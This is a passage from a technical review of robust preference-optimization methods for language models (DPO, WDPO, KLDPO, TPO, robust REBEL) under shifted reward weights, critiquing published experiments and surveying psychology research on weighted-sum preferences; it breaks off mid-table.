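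In the locked-car example, with the same $\beta$ and reference model as before, the least favorable weight between 0 and 1 is about 0.52. The optimal policy for that weight gives the full instructions 30% of the time and averages 0.62 on both rewards. Choosing response B every time would guarantee only 0.5. If the weights could range only from 0.7 to 0.9, the least favorable weight would be 0.7, and the robust policy would be the ordinary optimum for that weight.

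The worst-case score is a seriously flawed goal because it depends on where each reward's scale starts. Adding 0.3 to every helpfulness score changes no labels or preferences, but it makes helpfulness the easier reward to score well on. As a result, the least favorable weight in the example drops from 0.52 to 0, and the robust policy gives the full instructions 0.2% of the time instead of 30%.

Minimizing the worst regret avoids this, because a constant raises the policy's score and the oracle's equally. The solution is again the optimal policy for a single weight. A policy's regret, $V(\alpha) - J_\alpha(\pi)$, is convex in $\alpha$, so it is largest at one end of the range. If we average the regrets at $a$ and $b$ with shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the earlier formula for combining oracles shows that the policy with the lowest average regret is the oracle for the weight $\lambda a +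 (1-\lambda) b$. The best $\lambda$ makes the two regrets equal. For weights from 0.3 to 0.8 in the car example, that means training at about 0.57, which gives a worst regret of 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the policy trained at 0.8.

### The baseline this suggests

If the best robust policy is the ordinary optimum for some fixed weight, then plain DPO with a well-chosen training weight is a strong baseline for any robust method. An experimenter with the reward scores can label the same pairs at several weights, train a model with plain DPO on each set of labels, and report the model with the lowest worst-case regret. If DPO trained at $\alpha = 0.5$ outperforms a robust method, that method's advantage over DPO trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ is weak evidence that robust training helps.

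The comparison is somewhat unfair to robust DPO, which is trained on labels from only one set of weights, without information about which rewards produced them. The baseline shows how much a developer could gain by finding out what users might care about. It would be impressive if robust DPO closed most of the gap without that information.

The result is also exact only for unrestricted policies. The policies a language model can represent don't form a convex set, and DPO reaches the optimum for a weight only with randomly drawn labels and enough data. A robust method could therefore beat every plain DPO run in practice, but only because of these limitations.

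Some researchers already treat the reward weights as uncertain. The linear max-min method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) alternates between improving a policy and calculating the reward weights under which it scores worst. In a traffic simulation, the weights apply to speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The paper tracks the worst-case weights during training, so a developer can see which priorities the final policy guards against.

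### Groups with different priorities

When the data come from several groups of people, a developer can protect against a change in how common each group is. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimizes the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. It also offers a version that mixes the average loss with this worst-group loss, because focusing on the worst group can make the average much worse.

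If the groups have different priorities, this set contains the right kind of shift. Suppose one group labels every pair at $\alpha = 0.8$ and another labels the same pairs at $\alpha = 0.3$. By the same minimax argument, the best worst-group solution is ordinary DPO on some blend of the two groups' labels. With an equal blend, the locked-car pair gets as many labels for A as for B, so its target margin is zero. The model still learns a strong preference on pairs where the groups agree. None of the sets described earlier could distinguish these two kinds of pairs when labels are certain.

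But the method needs labels from people with the other priorities, which a reweighting test leaves out by design. Dividing the data in some other way doesn't replace those labels. Jian and Yang form six groups by clustering the prompts and responses by their embeddings, but all the labels still follow the same weights. Changing the mix of these groups therefore changes which texts the model is trained on most, without flipping any labels.

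*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. It fits several reward models to the data at once, then trains a policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) presents this and training on a weighted sum of rewards as two separate approaches, and notes that both take a lot of compute and can be unstable. The minimax result shows that, with unrestricted policies, the max-min policy also maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so the two approaches differ in how they choose the weights.

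This is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' proof that training on a single reward can't serve diverse preferences, because their proof concerns a reward model learned from everyone's pooled preferences, in which larger groups have more influence. The least favorable weighted sum is also a single reward, but it depends on which group would be worst off, not on group size.

### Could these methods help anyway?

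A robust loss might improve results under new weights even though its ambiguity set doesn't include those weights. TPO and DPO-PRO discourage large margins, and WDPO discourages a loss that depends on small details of the text. A model with weaker preferences does less badly when some of them turn out to be wrong. This argument is plausible, and it is the best one for expecting these methods to help in a reweighting test.

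The locked-car example shows how large the effect could be. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the policy trained at 0.8 has a regret of 0.23, while the untrained reference model has a regret of 0.09. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the reference model's regret is 0.04, so its worst-case regret is lower than the trained policy's. But this means a method can look robust because it has learned less. When one response is better on both rewards, a weaker preference for it increases regret at every weight.

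The size of the effect also depends on $\beta$. TPO's target margin at $\rho = 0.2$ is 1.39, which includes a factor of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, training can therefore multiply the odds of the preferred response by $4^{10}$, or about a million. In the car example, the model would still choose A almost every time. Jian and Yang's Llama experiments used radii of at most 0.05, which allow even larger margins.

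Developers can also weaken a model's preferences without an ambiguity set, by raising $\beta$, stopping training early or training on labels slightly below certainty. When margins are positive, TPO's preference-level loss equals the ordinary DPO loss with a share $\rho$ of the labels reversed. A fair test of a robust method should therefore compare it with these simpler options, tuned with equal care, and with the reference model.

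The experimenter can also report results separately for pairs with and without a tipping point, using the reward scores to tell them apart. If a method reduces the model's margins by the same proportion on both, it is acting as a general regularizer. A method that protects against changed priorities would reduce margins mainly on the pairs with a tipping point, where the rewards conflict.

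## What have the experiments found?

Three papers have tested robust DPO by reweighting rewards, and in all three the robust methods usually score higher than plain DPO once the weights change. But they often score higher at the training weights too, so part of their advantage is unrelated to changed priorities. When the weights change, a robust method's score drops less than DPO's in only some of the results, and none of these tests includes a DPO model tuned to be more cautious.

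### From fear to anger

The simplest test used GPT-2, a small language model, and short social media texts that express emotions. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the texts, then had it write two continuations from the first four tokens of each one. Their classifier scored the continuations for anger and fear. The preference labels gave anger a weight of 0.1, so fear counted nine times as much. They trained one model with plain DPO, one with WDPO (which penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the embeddings) and one with KLDPO (which gives more weight to high-loss examples). Then they scored all three models as they shifted the weight toward anger.

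DPO scored best near the training weight, but its score dropped sharply as the weight on anger increased. The scores of WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly constant and overtook DPO's. The pattern was the same whether the mixture added the two scores or multiplied them.

Sahu and Wells repeated the test and found the same order, but they describe the improvement from WDPO and KLDPO as modest. Their own methods add an ambiguity set to REBEL, the training rule that fits reward differences directly. These robust versions of REBEL beat plain DPO by more, and the one with the chi-squared divergence kept a high score at every weight. Both papers show these results in graphs, without a table of scores.

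The comparison between REBEL and DPO reflects differences in feedback as well as robustness. For each pair, REBEL receives the exact difference in reward, while DPO receives one label drawn at random. REBEL's richer feedback may have helped it a lot because the runs were short, with 40 rounds of 64 new pairs, or 2,560 pairs in all. Comparing each robust method with the plain method it modifies is fairer, but the scores are still noisy because they are averages over 64 prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of such an average can be as large as 0.06 if the model writes one response per prompt.

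Xu and colleagues do not make clear how they labeled the preference data, and this affects what the results mean. In their main text, they draw labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. In their appendix, the preferred continuation is "determined based on a mixed metric", which may mean that the higher score always wins. With random draws, a clearly fearful text beats an unemotional one only about 71% of the time, so the data contain many contrary labels for KLDPO to emphasize. If the higher score always wins, there are no contrary labels to emphasize.

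The other uncertainty is how the replication scored emotions. The main text describes a separate score for each emotion, as in the original test, so a text that is both angry and fearful could score close to 1 at every weight. But in their appendix, Sahu and Wells describe an ordinary classifier that assigns each text to one of six emotions. Its probabilities would sum to 1, so no text could score above 0.5 at equal weights, and no model could have a worst-case score above 0.5.

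### What a level score means

Under convex mixing, each model's score is a straight line in $\alpha$, and a flat line means its average anger and average fear are equal. If a robust model beats DPO when only anger counts, its responses are angrier on average, and the rest of the line adds no information.

The training labels gave anger little weight, so why would a robust model's responses be angrier than DPO's? One possibility is that it moved less far from the starting model. Suppose the starting model averages 0.2 for both emotions, and DPO raises fear to 0.9 and lowers anger to 0.05. A third model answers like the starting model half the time and like the DPO model the other half:

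| | Average fear | Average anger | Score at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Half and half | 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The half-and-half model has a flatter line than DPO and overtakes it once $\alpha$ passes 0.82. It looks more robust only because it has learned half as much. The published comparisons don't include the starting model, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning less.

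This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' results well, because their robust models scored below DPO near the training weight. It fits the chi-squared version of REBEL less well. If that model's line is both level and high, its responses must score well on both emotions, and a model that had merely learned less would do that only if it scored well on both to begin with.

Geometric mixing is a different test because it rewards anger much more strongly during training. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a text with a fear score of 1 and an anger score of 0.001 scores 0.90 under convex mixing and 0.50 under geometric mixing. Raising its anger score to 1 would add 0.10 to the convex score and 0.50 to the geometric score. Training on the geometric mixture therefore strongly favors including some anger from the beginning, even though the weight on anger is the same.

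### Helpfulness, honesty and other qualities

Anger and fear are easy to control, but they don't resemble what most users want. For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, prompts from HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM's separate quality scores. They labeled pairs of responses using two qualities, weighted equally, trained for four passes over the data, and scored the models on five measures: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three pairs of training qualities they tried.

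The paper describes three of the five measures as unseen in training, but this is true of only one of the three runs:

| Training qualities | Measures that were also training qualities | Unseen measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and complexity | None | 5 |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness and coherence | Coherence | 4 |
| HelpSteer correctness and helpfulness | Correctness and helpfulness | 3 |

"Unseen" also overstates how separate these measures are from training. ArmoRM's overall score combines all of its individual scores, including the two used for training. Most of the individual scores correlate with verbosity, so a method that produces longer responses could improve on several measures at once.

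The last run in the table shows most clearly that WDPO and KLDPO are not only more robust than DPO to changed preferences but also better before any change. They beat DPO on both of the qualities that determined the training labels, so they must also beat it on any weighted sum of the two, including the equal mixture used in training.

In another test, Xu and colleagues again trained at $\alpha = 0.5$, then scored the models at seven weights from 0 to 1. With honesty and complexity as the two qualities, WDPO and KLDPO clearly beat DPO whether the weight moved above or below 0.5. With helpfulness and coherence, WDPO was more robust than KLDPO. With truthfulness and complexity, both did well.

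This design has a limitation that comes from the straight lines. Let $L(\alpha)$ be a robust model's lead over DPO at weight $\alpha$. It is the difference between two lines, so it is also a line, and

$$L(0.5) = \frac{L(0) + L(1)}{2}$$

A model that leads DPO by 0.03 at one end and 0.01 at the other must lead by 0.02 at the training weight, which is midway between them. After a shift, the lead can grow on one side only if it shrinks by the same amount on the other. A test that starts from the middle can still show that a method protects the side where DPO is weakest, but one would expect any method that trains better in general to beat DPO at both ends.

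DPO may have been a weak baseline here. The experiment used $\beta = 0.01$, a small penalty that lets the model move far from its starting point, and four passes over the data may have led the model to overfit the training pairs. If so, any method that limits overfitting could outperform DPO at every weight.

Sahu and Wells ran a similar test on 128 prompts. Plain DPO and plain REBEL did noticeably worse on the unseen measures, WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL recovered more. The paper describes the two training qualities, helpfulness and correctness, as equally weighted in one sentence but gives $\alpha = 0.1$ in another. The inconsistency probably makes little difference, because moving weight between those two qualities changes few labels.

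### A larger change, measured by accuracy

Jian and Yang report the most detailed numbers. They returned to anger and fear but used newer base models. They trained at $\alpha = 0.2$, tested at $\alpha = 0.8$, and measured accuracy on existing pairs instead of average reward. Their method, TPO, allows for flipped labels, altered prompts and a changed mix of groups.

| Base model | Method | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Accuracy at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Change |
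|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.87% | 82.93% | −3.94 |
| | WDPO | 84.87% | 84.01% | −0.86 |
| | TPO | 86.95% | 85.44% | −1.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.75% | 86.91% | −1.84 |
| | WDPO | 87.53% | 85.28% | −2.25 |
| | TPO | 90.57% | 88.25% | −2.32 |

On Qwen, both robust methods lose less accuracy than DPO. WDPO starts two points behind DPO and finishes one point ahead, as a method that protects against a shift should. On Llama, WDPO is less accurate than DPO at both weights and loses slightly more accuracy. TPO is more accurate than DPO at both weights, but its lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.3.

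These are averages over three runs with different random seeds. On Qwen, the standard deviations at the two weights were 0.32 and 0.49 points for DPO, 0.29 and 0.65 for WDPO, and 0.70 and 1.13 for TPO. WDPO's drop was 3.1 points smaller than DPO's, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the errors are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. On Llama, the standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.22 for DPO and 1.03 and 0.96 for WDPO. Their drops differed by 0.4 points, which is well within that noise. Three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, and the spread doesn't include variation from using a different set of test pairs.

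The size of the drop is a poor measure by itself, as the results for Dr.DPO show. Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to high-loss examples, fell only 1.3 points on Llama, from 84.2% to 82.9%, the smallest drop of any method in the table. But it still ended four points below DPO, so users with the new priorities would have been better off with DPO.

Reversing the weights on anger and fear was also a mild shift. On Qwen, it lowered DPO's score by 3.9 points. In separate tests, Jian and Yang replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, which lowered the score by 3.7 points, or changed how common each group of texts was, which lowered it by 5.1. Making all three changes at once lowered it by 4.3 points, less than changing the group sizes alone.

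On Qwen, the part of TPO designed for preference shift, used alone, reached 83.3% at the new weights, only 0.35 points above DPO. The part that perturbs the prompts' embeddings reached 85.0% on its own. WDPO also works on embeddings, so the improvement on Qwen probably comes mostly from making the model less sensitive to small changes in the text, rather than from allowing for flipped labels.

### How many labels could have flipped?

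Jian and Yang don't report the flip rate, but their accuracies limit it if the test pairs were the same at both weights. A trained model orders each pair one way. If the label flips, the model is wrong under either the old label or the new one, and never under both. If the label stays the same, the model is wrong under both or neither. Let $f$ be the flip rate, $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ the model's two error rates, and $u$ the share of all pairs that keep their label and that the model gets wrong. Then

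$$e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}} = f + 2u$$

Since $u$ can't be negative, the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. For TPO on Llama-3.2-1B, the error rates are 9.43% and 11.75%, so at most 21.2% of the labels flipped. For the pairs used with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same calculation gives a limit of 27.6%. If anger and fear were uncorrelated and their differences were normally distributed with equal spread, this change of weights would flip 34% of the labels.

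Pairing the best of eight continuations with the worst probably kept the rate low. Consider three typical continuations:

| Continuation | Anger | Fear | Score at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Angry | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the best continuation is the fearful one and the worst is the one with neither emotion. The fearful continuation still scores higher than the other at $\alpha = 0.8$, so the label doesn't flip. A flip requires an angry continuation to be the worst of the eight, which can't happen if any of the others shows neither emotion. The dataset also includes joy, sadness and love, so most prompts probably had at least one such continuation.

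The equation also distinguishes higher overall accuracy from real protection against the shift. When a pair's label flips, a method that is right under the new label is wrong under the old one. Every method therefore averages 50% on flipped pairs across the two weights, and its average lead over DPO comes entirely from pairs that keep their labels. Half the difference between its leads at the new and old weights is the additional share of pairs, compared with DPO, on which it picks the new label over the old one.

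The table applies this to all published comparisons of WDPO and TPO with DPO, including those on two larger base models, where Jian and Yang tested only TPO. Values are in percentage points.

| Method and base model | Lead over DPO at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Lead at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Gain on pairs that keep their labels | Gain on pairs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | −2.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
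| TPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| TPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| WDPO, Llama-3.2-1B | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| TPO, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| TPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.3 |

On the Qwen models, but not the Llama models, the robust methods agree with the new labels more often than DPO does. On the Llama models, TPO's whole advantage comes from pairs whose labels never changed. TPO's largest lead at the training weight is 5.3 points, on Llama-3.2-3B, where it gives no protection against the shift.

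The limit on the flip rate and the division of the gains are valid only if the test pairs stayed the same, which the paper leaves unclear. If Jian and Yang selected the best and worst continuations again at $\alpha = 0.8$, a typical test pair would contrast an angry continuation with one that shows neither emotion.

Jian and Yang also reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels, keeping the test set clean and the weights unchanged. When they chose the pairs at random, a method designed for random noise did best, though TPO generally beat DPO. When they reversed the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO did best at the higher reversal rates. This is useful evidence about corrupted data, but not about changed preferences, because the people the model serves want the same thing throughout.

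### Results on other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues report their largest improvements on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which doesn't test a controlled preference shift. They trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and evaluated them on the leaderboard's benchmarks, which include mathematics problems, science questions and instructions whose completion a program can check. These benchmarks measure whether answers are correct. They contain no second set of preferences over the training pairs, so they provide no flip rate or other measure of how far priorities moved. A method can score higher on them just by doing less damage to the model's existing knowledge.

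There are signs that this is what happened. Jian and Yang trained the same base models with plain DPO on different prompts, also labeled with ArmoRM, and evaluated them on the same leaderboard:

| Base model and benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 8% | 19% | 21% |
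| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 3% | 22% | 20% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO scored 22% in mathematics, compared with 3% for plain DPO. Plain DPO reached 20% in the other paper, but the training data and settings differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 3% score suggests that DPO damaged the model in the first setup and that KLDPO mostly avoided the damage. On a benchmark of multistep reasoning, the same model did worse with KLDPO than with DPO, scoring 36% rather than 44%.

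WDPO's advantage on this leaderboard also did not appear in Jian and Yang's results. On Llama-3.2-1B, Xu and colleagues found that WDPO followed instructions slightly better than DPO, scoring 49% to 52% against DPO's 48%. Jian and Yang found that it did worse, scoring 48% against DPO's 51%. In their tests, WDPO averaged 28.0% over all six benchmarks, compared with 28.3% for DPO and 28.8% for TPO.

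Sahu and Wells tested a move between datasets. They trained on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's labels, then measured accuracy on human-labeled pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

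The robust methods beat their plain versions in every case, though not by much. The reported uncertainties are 1.1 to 1.6 points, close to the sampling error expected from a test set of about 1,000 pairs. WDPO's 1.4-point lead over DPO on the smaller model is within that range. The chi-squared version's 3.5-point lead over plain REBEL is more convincing. Switching from DPO to plain REBEL, which has no protection against shifts, gained about as much as switching from DPO to KLDPO.

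In this test the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels all changed together, so the results can't show which change the robust methods handled better. It would help to know how often ArmoRM itself agrees with the HH-RLHF labels. If ArmoRM gets 78% right, a model that scores 78% may have lost no accuracy from the switch to HH-RLHF. If ArmoRM gets 90% right, much of the gap probably comes from training.

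### The missing controls

The most important omission is a test of plain DPO with a higher $\beta$, which would keep the model closer to its starting point and flatten DPO's line. The reweighting tests fix $\beta$ in advance, at 0.1 for the emotion experiments and 0.01 for Xu and colleagues' Llama models. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which introduced Dr.DPO, argues that DPO already has some robustness to low-quality data and that $\beta$ plays a critical role in it.

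The robust methods had more settings to tune than DPO. Jian and Yang list ranges for five of TPO's settings, which allow 640 combinations, and chose among them by accuracy on validation pairs labeled at the training weight. They were right to use the old weights, which kept the new preferences out of the tuning. But with $\beta$ and the learning rate fixed, DPO had nothing comparable to tune, so some of TPO's lead at $\alpha = 0.2$ may come from this search.

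Stopping early is another way to limit how far training moves a model. Xu and colleagues tested it only on the leaderboard, where it made little difference. DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model followed 48% of instructions whether it trained for two, four or six passes over the data. This result doesn't show how stopping early would affect the emotion test, which measures how much anger the responses retain and in which every model trained for 40 passes.

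No paper trained plain DPO at intermediate weights, although in theory the best robust policy is the ordinary optimum for some fixed weight. In the emotion test, this control would only require training two more copies of GPT-2, one on the same pairs relabeled at $\alpha = 0.3$ and one on the pairs relabeled at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The experiments also include no oracle policies, so the results don't show how much of DPO's drop comes from training on the wrong weights. If GPT-2 can rarely write angry continuations of these prompts, even a model trained for anger would score low, and a robust method could recover little of the drop.

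These controls would need little compute, since each emotion run fits on a single graphics processor. Under convex mixing, average anger and average fear scores fully describe each model's performance, so an experimenter could plot one against the other for the starting model, the oracles, and plain DPO at several values of $\beta$, stopping times and training weights. If WDPO or KLDPO scores higher on both emotions than any plain DPO model does, it provides an improvement that tuning plain DPO didn't. If its point lies among those of the plain DPO models, a developer could get the same robustness by changing one setting in plain DPO.

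## Do people weigh qualities against each other as a weighted sum?

The reweighting test uses a single number, $\alpha$, to describe a person's priorities at one moment. Someone with $\alpha = 0.8$ would give up to four points of harmlessness for one more point of helpfulness, regardless of the prompt or how harmful the response already is. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people choose this way. A weighted sum predicts many kinds of judgment well, but it fails for people who rule out some options no matter what other merits they have.

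### What a weighted sum assumes

One quality compensates for another if enough of it can make up for a shortage of the other. In a weighted sum, every quality compensates for every other at a constant rate. A more general form, additive utility, lets the rate vary:

$$V(x,y) = v_1\big(r_1(x,y)\big) + v_2\big(r_2(x,y)\big)$$

The functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ convert each score into value. A weighted sum is the case where both functions are straight lines. If $v_2$ is curved, the first improvements in harmlessness could be worth much more than later ones.

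Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, is the standard account of when additive utility can represent someone's preferences. With three or more qualities, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that when two options are equal on some qualities, the level they share doesn't affect which option the person prefers. For example, someone who prefers a short, rough answer to a long, precise one when both are polite must also prefer it when both are rude.

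With only two qualities, additive utility also requires a person's trade-offs to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone is indifferent between low helpfulness with medium harmlessness and medium helpfulness with low harmlessness. Suppose they are also indifferent between medium helpfulness with high harmlessness and high helpfulness with medium harmlessness. They must then be indifferent between low helpfulness with high harmlessness and high helpfulness with low harmlessness. Someone could violate this condition by tolerating low harmlessness in a moderately helpful response but not in a highly helpful one.

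The condition is stricter when outcomes are uncertain, as they are with a model that samples its responses. Preferences must then depend only on how likely each level of each quality is, not on which levels occur together. Suppose two models are each helpful in half of their responses and harmless in half. The first model's helpful responses are all harmless, while the second's are all harmful. Every weighted sum gives the two models the same average score. But working instructions for a bomb are worse than useless ones, so the second model's harmful responses are worse than the first's. For such prompts, more helpfulness makes a response worse, which no positive weight on helpfulness can express.

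### Why a sum often predicts well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes the classic case for simple sums. It predicts the University of Oregon psychology faculty's later ratings of 111 graduate students from their test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. An equally weighted sum of the three standardized numbers correlated at 0.48 with the ratings. A sum with weights fitted to part of the data correlated at 0.38 with the remaining ratings. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 of the students.

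Linear models of the judges themselves are more relevant here, because describing a preference is different from predicting an outcome. Researchers collect many of an expert's judgments, fit a weighted sum to them, and use the sum in place of the expert. Dawes found that these models usually predicted outcomes better than the experts they were fitted to. In one study, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who made diagnoses from a personality test.

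In an apparent exception, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. But many of the financial ratios the officers used had very lopsided distributions. When another researcher corrected for this before fitting the sums, 72% of the models beat their officers. How well a sum works can therefore depend on how one rescales the scores before adding them.

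None of this shows that experts add up weighted scores in their heads, and Dawes doesn't claim it does. He explains that a sum works well whenever a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. Many rules meet that condition, including multiplication. If two qualities vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the scores of a person who multiplies them would correlate at 0.93 with a plain sum.

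Dawes also argues that people are good at picking out and scoring the relevant qualities but bad at combining them. Labels for language models fit this pattern. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and safety. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Individual workers may have combined the two qualities inconsistently, or different workers may have used different weights. If individual workers were inconsistent, a sum with fixed weights could represent a person's priorities with less noise than that person's own labels.

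### Users as weights over learned rewards

Newer work uses weighted sums to adapt a chatbot to each user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

Each user has their own weights $\lambda_{ij}$, while all users share the base functions $\phi_j$. A neural network learns both from many users' comparisons, so nobody decides in advance that one base function is helpfulness and another harmlessness. For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights, asking about the pairs that would reduce its uncertainty most. In one test, it learned as much from 15 comparisons chosen this way as from more than 40 chosen at random. Using more than six base functions helped little on a version of PRISM extended with simulated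 labels. PRISM is a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people.

The method was also tested on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The system learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

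A weighted sum thus captured something useful about real people from very few choices. But the volunteers didn't try any method that combined qualities differently, so the experiment can't show that people add them up. The base functions also came from simulated users with traits such as a preference for concise answers. People can easily trade qualities like these against each other, but they may not trade safety as easily.

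Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users to compare the weighted sum with PAL, a method that gives each user an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. Under PAL, a response can be too long as well as too short. After ten choices by a new user, responses adapted with the weighted sum beat unadapted ones 83% of the time, while responses adapted with PAL beat them 59% of the time.

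This large advantage doesn't appear in a later test on human preferences. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, measured how well several methods predict choices in PRISM:

| Method | How it represents a user | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | No differences between users | 60.1% |
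| LoRe | Weighted sum | 60.0% |
| PAL | Ideal point | 60.8% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues' method | Weighted sum, with uncertainty about the weights | 61.8% |

PersonalLLM's simulated users follow weighted sums by construction. The same new method predicted 95.3% of their choices, compared with 90.4% for the shared reward. For new simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 81.1%, compared with 90.5% for the shared reward. The new method's gain was much smaller on PRISM, which may be because a weighted sum describes real people badly, or because PRISM's average of fewer than six conversations per person is too little data to estimate anyone's weights.

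### Choices that fixed weights can't produce

A weighted sum gives every option one number, so it predicts that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that people sometimes prefer C to A instead, and that these cycles are predictable. In one experiment, the prize in a series of gambles fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00 in small steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, whose chances looked almost the same, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky had picked the eight participants because they had this tendency in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

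In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed a theory called elimination by aspects. A person picks one feature, usually an important one, rejects every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. The online encyclopedia entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveler who first rejects all hotels with fewer than three stars, even those with excellent reviews, and then compares the remaining hotels by distance from the beach and then by guest reviews.

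Ordinary preference labels may not reveal whether people add up weighted qualities or eliminate options. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) proved that the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice among several options, is a special case of elimination by aspects. With two options, the multinomial logit is the Bradley-Terry model. Labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly could therefore come from someone who chooses by elimination.

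People who never combine qualities seem to be rare, at least when they choose between gambles. Birnbaum (2010) tested a family of rules in which a person compares options on one quality at a time and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. Very few people showed the preference cycles that one prominent version predicts, and few people's choices fit any rule in the family. The most common patterns fit a model in which people average the possible prizes but give extra weight to the worse ones. This supports the idea that people combine qualities, but not the idea that they use fixed weights.

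Weights can also depend on which options are available. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found, in an experiment on risky choices, that people give a quality more weight when its range across the options widens. In a preference dataset, a label could therefore depend on which other responses the annotator saw. If an annotator ranks four responses and one is extremely harmful, harmlessness may count for more in all six pairwise comparisons. Standardizing a reward has the opposite effect, because each point of reward counts for less when the rewards are more spread out.

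More labels won't necessarily average out these departures from a fixed weighted sum. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviewed the evidence on inconsistent choices and found that many of the inconsistencies are related and reflect common regularities in behavior.

Some people refuse to make certain trade-offs. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend \$1 million either on an operation to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. Psychologists call a value "protected" or "sacred" when people consider it wrong even to weigh it against something like money.

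People who refuse a trade-off in principle may still accept some forms of it. For example, driving across town to save money means accepting a tiny risk of death. Annotators could treat harmlessness the same way, rejecting any response that helps someone build a weapon but tolerating a slightly careless joke in an otherwise better answer.

### A harmlessness threshold

Suppose someone considers a response acceptable only if its harmlessness is at least 0.5. They prefer any acceptable response to any unacceptable one, and otherwise prefer the more helpful response.

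| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| K | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| L | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.6 | 1.0 |

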